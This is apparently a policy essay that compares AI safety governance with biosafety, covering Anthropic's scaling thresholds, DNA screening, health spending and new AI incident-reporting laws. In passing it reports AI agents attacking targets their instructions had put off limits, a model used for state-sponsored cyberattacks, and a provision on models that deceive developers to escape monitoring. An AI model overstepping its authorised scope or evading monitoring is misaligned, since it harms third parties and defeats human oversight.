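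### A threshold of two

The thresholds outside biology are just as ambiguous. One of Anthropic's current thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company treats it as met if AI plausibly explains much of a doubling in the rate of progress, meaning two years' worth of progress in one. In the policy's example, if more computing power and better methods together normally improve models by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the rate would mean a factor of 81. Anthropic revised this threshold twice between April and July 2026 and admitted that it had been hard to define precisely.

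In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Biosafety committees also face hard cases, but they seldom have to classify an organism based on forecasts about future ones.

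Three weeks later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the decision was proactive and not forced by any incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. So Anthropic could still pause without the old levels, but its managers decided when the pause would start and will decide when it ends. Under the 2023 policy, both decisions were supposed to depend on whether the safeguards matched the model.

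### What other companies and governments copied

The general approach spread quickly while Anthropic was dismantling its own levels. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Anthropic counts both among its policy's successes. It also says the principles behind such frameworks informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, all of which call for developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Some of these laws also create reporting duties, which are relevant to Manheim's contrast on standards. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the outside research centre GovAI, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

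Other AI companies mainly adopted the practice of deciding in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what to do about them. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities with labels such as "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind sets separate "critical capability levels" for different dangers. Neither approach needs the four biosafety tiers, and the closest predecessor of both is arguably the work at ARC Evals. The biosafety comparison probably helped Anthropic explain the idea, though there is no good way to tell how much.

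### How much of this the biosafety model explains

Anthropic blames the failure of its levels on immature tests, politics and the difficulty of acting alone, and doesn't blame the biosafety model. Its account deserves some suspicion, because admitting that its design was wrong would be awkward. But any company that set thresholds for untested abilities would have had the same problems, even if it hadn't used biosafety levels as a model.

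Manheim could reply that these problems are disanalogies, since he had already contrasted the two fields on agreed tests and on policymakers' willingness to require safeguards. The record supports him strongly on testing. It also supports him on the graded levels, the part of the policy taken most directly from biology, which Anthropic dropped for reasons unrelated to politics or cost. Yet the comparison didn't stop the company from building ASL-3, and every version of the policy kept the basic rule of stronger precautions for greater dangers. Manheim's mild conclusion, which allows for borrowed strategies, fits this history better than his title does.

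The commenter from the BSL-3 laboratory may have found the more serious fault. Anthropic wrote its own levels, judged its own models against them and rewrote them when the higher ones looked out of reach, which a biology laboratory can't do. Outside oversight would bring AI closer to biosafety than the numbered levels did, and Anthropic now says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough.

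## Do the three contrasts hold in 2026?

Only one of Manheim's three contrasts, the one about attack surface, concerns the nature of the threats, though he presents all three as the same kind of evidence. The other two mostly describe institutions that AI lacked in 2024 and could acquire, so someone could accept both and conclude that AI should copy biology's institutions.

The best answer is that a gap doesn't prove biology has the right thing to fill it. Biology's institutions also developed in response to the nature of biological threats, so copies of them might not work for AI. For instance, a reporting office without an agreed definition of an incident might collect thousands of reports that nobody could compare. This is a good argument against copying biology wholesale, but it doesn't weaken the case for building something.

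The distinction also suggests that the difference in attack surface has changed little in the two and a half years since, whereas institutions can change quickly if governments want them to.

### Bodies and networks

In 2024, Manheim's worry about insecure computer systems was still partly a forecast. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, though the group broke into only a few of its targets. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacking targets that their instructions had put off limits. People chose the targets in the first case but not in the second. Both cases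 support Manheim's worry about computers, but neither is much evidence about the courts and governments that are also on his list.

He doesn't mention that a static target like the body, while easier to study, is also harder to repair, which weakens his point. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months, a record, to go from a published genetic sequence to authorisation. But software owners often don't install the fixes, and each new version can bring new flaws.

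The strongest challenge from biology came seven months after the post, when Adamala and 37 other scientists (2024) warned against creating mirror-image bacteria, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Human immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, but the enzymes that cut them fit only the usual form, so the body might barely respond to a mirror infection. Animals and plants could be just as vulnerable, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect the mirror kind. The scientists thought nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade.

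This weakens Manheim's claim that eons of adaptation have made bodies defensible, because bodies have adapted only to the kinds of life they have met. An organism that could spread through soil, crops and people would also have a much wider attack surface than the ones he had in mind. But his other reason still stands, because researchers could explain which immune defences would fail, and why, long before anyone had made a mirror bacterium, and nobody can give a comparable account of how an economy would respond to a hostile AI system. The contrast in attack surface still holds for natural pathogens and engineered ones that resemble them, but it is much weaker for organisms unlike anything in nature.

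### The money

Manheim's figure for global health spending, "tens of trillions" of dollars, was wrong when he wrote it. That phrase would mean at least $20 trillion, or about a fifth of the world economy. The standard estimate, from the World Health Organization (WHO), was $9.8 trillion in 2021, a record at the time and 10.3% of the world economy. The total was again $9.8 trillion in 2022, a fall after inflation, according to ThePrint's *In 1st real-term drop since 2000, global health spends fell in 2022*. WHO (2025) found that health's share of the economy in 2023 was above its 2019 level but below the pandemic peak, so spending can't have doubled before Manheim wrote.

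The money is also very unevenly spread. Manheim argues that governments can redirect it in an emergency, but poor countries have the least to redirect if an outbreak starts there. According to the WHO, low-income countries had 8% of the world's people in 2021 and 0.24% of its health spending. That is about $24 billion, or less than $40 per person, compared with around $4,000 in high-income countries.

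His figure for AI, "optimistically a few tens of millions of dollars" a year, was too low. In April 2023 the British government alone announced £100 million, to be spent over more than one year, for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The figure is also hard to reconcile with his estimate of up to a few thousand people. If 2,000 people shared $40 million, each would have $20,000 a year for salary, office and computing, and AI companies pay their safety researchers many times that.

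Any estimate of current spending on AI safety depends on whether it includes company staff. At $300,000 each, 1,000 full-time researchers would cost $300 million a year, so several hundred million dollars seems a fair rough guess for 2026. Philanthropy could add much more, since in October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion, with no timetable, to be split between curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. If AI safety work now receives $500 million a year, health spending is about 20,000 times larger. Manheim's figures implied a factor of around a million, but his contrast still holds at the lower ratio.

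### Weapons and accidents

Manheim wrote that breaches of the biological weapons treaty were limited to "a few small and unsuccessful attempts in the past decades". This is wrong if "the past decades" include the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, but secretly expanded its weapons programme at about the time the treaty took effect in 1975. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons, although nobody used them in a war. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

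If he meant the years since then, his claim is stronger, although the US State Department has said in recent years that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes. Outsiders can't easily check, because the treaty has no inspectors and negotiations to add some collapsed in 2001.

The record on terrorism supports him. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which thanks Manheim for his comments, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Georgetown researcher Steph Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. But it is hard to credit the treaty with how rare these attacks are. Manheim later explained that few people want to commit terrorism and fewer have the skills, which would be true without any treaty. The FBI concluded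 that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, part of the system meant to protect people.

Manheim and the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis had published *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a dataset of 71 accidental or deliberate exposures to highly infectious agents. It shows that accidents continued through decades of safety work, but not whether they became rarer. Determining that would require knowing how much laboratory work people did and how many accidents went unpublished.

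Surveys of laboratory-acquired infections give some idea of the trend:

| Period | Known infections | Deaths | Infections per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1930–1978 (Sulkin and Pike) | 4,079 | 168 | about 83 |
| 1979–1999 (Harding and Byers) | 1,267 | 22 | about 60 |
| 2000–2021 (Blacksell and colleagues) | 309 | 8 | about 14 |

The surveys used different methods and all missed unreported infections, so the steepness of the fall may be misleading. Still, laboratory work expanded enormously over these decades, and the decline could only be false if reporting had become much worse. Manheim is probably right that the accident rate has fallen greatly.

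But counting infected workers can miss the worst accidents. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria in its exhaust, infecting more than 10,000 people. The number of accidents could also rise again. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will lead more people to attempt advanced biological work, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories outside the usual safety systems. Most would mean no harm but might not know how to work safely.

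### Cuts to public health and checks on DNA orders

The biological institutions that Manheim described as taking decades to build have also weakened since 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration laid off nearly 25% of the staff of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Transformer said this had dramatically reduced the capacity of the agencies that track disease, approve medicines and fund research. The United States, the system's biggest contributor, left WHO in January 2026. Poorer countries face aid cuts and rising debt payments, according to the announcement of WHO's *State of Health Financing Globally 2026*, which is due on 12 December 2026.

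The rules on synthetic DNA have improved slowly. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by checking it against known dangerous sequences and finding out who the customer is. A week before Manheim's post, the White House issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. It was due to start in April 2025 but never took full effect. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

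Under the new policy, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. The earlier framework would have started at 200. Short orders matter because someone could buy a dangerous sequence in small pieces and join them together. Suppliers must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must not run any job that verified software hasn't approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

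The policy doesn't fully apply until October 2027, and it doesn't bind private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend the rules to everyone, but NTI thinks the sponsors still need to combine the bills.

Screening is even patchier abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would want to keep their American customers.

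Manheim was right in 2024 that biology had far more protection than AI, and it still does. But his figures exaggerated the difference, which has since shrunk. AI developers now use safeguards that barely existed when he wrote, such as the classifiers in Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, and the United States has cut back its defences against disease.

### What AI developers must report

The post's paragraph on AI standards is the most out of date. Its claim that no body existed to receive reports was slightly too strong even in 2024, because the AI Incident Database, run by volunteers and a non-profit, had accepted them from the public since 2020. An American executive order also required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the federal government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. But no government office had the job of collecting reports when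 an advanced model caused harm. Three sets of rules have since changed that.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state, with a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |

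In California, a developer that finds an imminent danger of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In August 2026, the EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Its voluntary code of practice sets more specific deadlines for an initial report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

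New York's 72-hour deadline matches the ones for reporting data breaches under EU privacy law and cyberattacks under the state's existing rules for banks. Lawmakers could fill part of the gap that Manheim identified without borrowing from biology, which supports the answer to the "copy biology" argument.

But AI regulators could learn from the reporting rules for pathogens. An American laboratory that works with the most dangerous pathogens must report immediately if a worker is exposed, even if nobody falls ill. Under California's law, AI developers must report stolen weights or a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is hurt. They must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An AI system that broke into another company's network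 and injured nobody might never appear in the state's records. GovAI proposes building on the American reporting scheme for pathogens to create a central registry that would include near misses. Its proposal covers only AI used in biology, but people can also learn from near misses in other uses of AI before anyone is hurt.

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal law on the most advanced AI models, and no international agreement bans developing dangerous ones. Countries have agreed to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that a health event may be an international emergency, but they have no equivalent agreement for AI. So Manheim's contrast in standards still holds between countries and for American federal law, but developers now have somewhere to report.

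### Rasmussen's leaking laboratories

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) uses the comparison that Manheim distrusts to expose the gap he described. Her satire retells recent AI containment failures as virus leaks. A novel virus escapes from Lab 1, recognisably OpenAI, and infects a competing laboratory. Another reaches Europe. Lab 2, recognisably Anthropic, has its own leak and boasts of having made something too dangerous to share. Labs 3 and 4 then announce leaks, and the first two say they have had thousands. Between these episodes, an imagined member of the public asks for an investigation, then stricter regulation, and finally an end to self-regulation.

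Rasmussen's satire works because it relies on a narrow similarity. Both kinds of laboratory can let something dangerous out, and readers already expect an outside investigation when a virus escapes. The satire doesn't require AI to spread like a disease or attack bodies. Manheim could accept this limited comparison, and it makes his point about missing standards more vivid than his own list does.

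Rasmussen is less convincing about virology. She writes that virologists "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks", while Manheim says laboratories often ignore the weak requirements to follow safety rules. In 2014, staff found vials of smallpox in an unlocked storage room at the US National Institutes of Health, although only two laboratories in the world were supposed to have the virus. The US government tightened its limits on dangerous pathogen experiments in July 2026, which suggests it thought the old rules were inadequate.

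She also has an interest in defending her field. Honigsbaum quotes her charge that AI companies promote fears of "imaginary bioweapons" to avoid scrutiny of their own products. Yet Anthropic's Dario Amodei raised those fears in a letter that asked for regulation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman echoed his request. They may want rules that suit them, but that is different from wanting no rules.

In the satire, nobody notices Lab 1's early leaks because the viruses don't make anyone very sick, and the laboratory admits to them only when its competitors are about to report them. Because of the weakness in California's law, an AI company there can often keep quiet about a comparable escape until it hurts someone, whereas a virologist who let a dangerous pathogen out would have to report it even if nobody fell ill.
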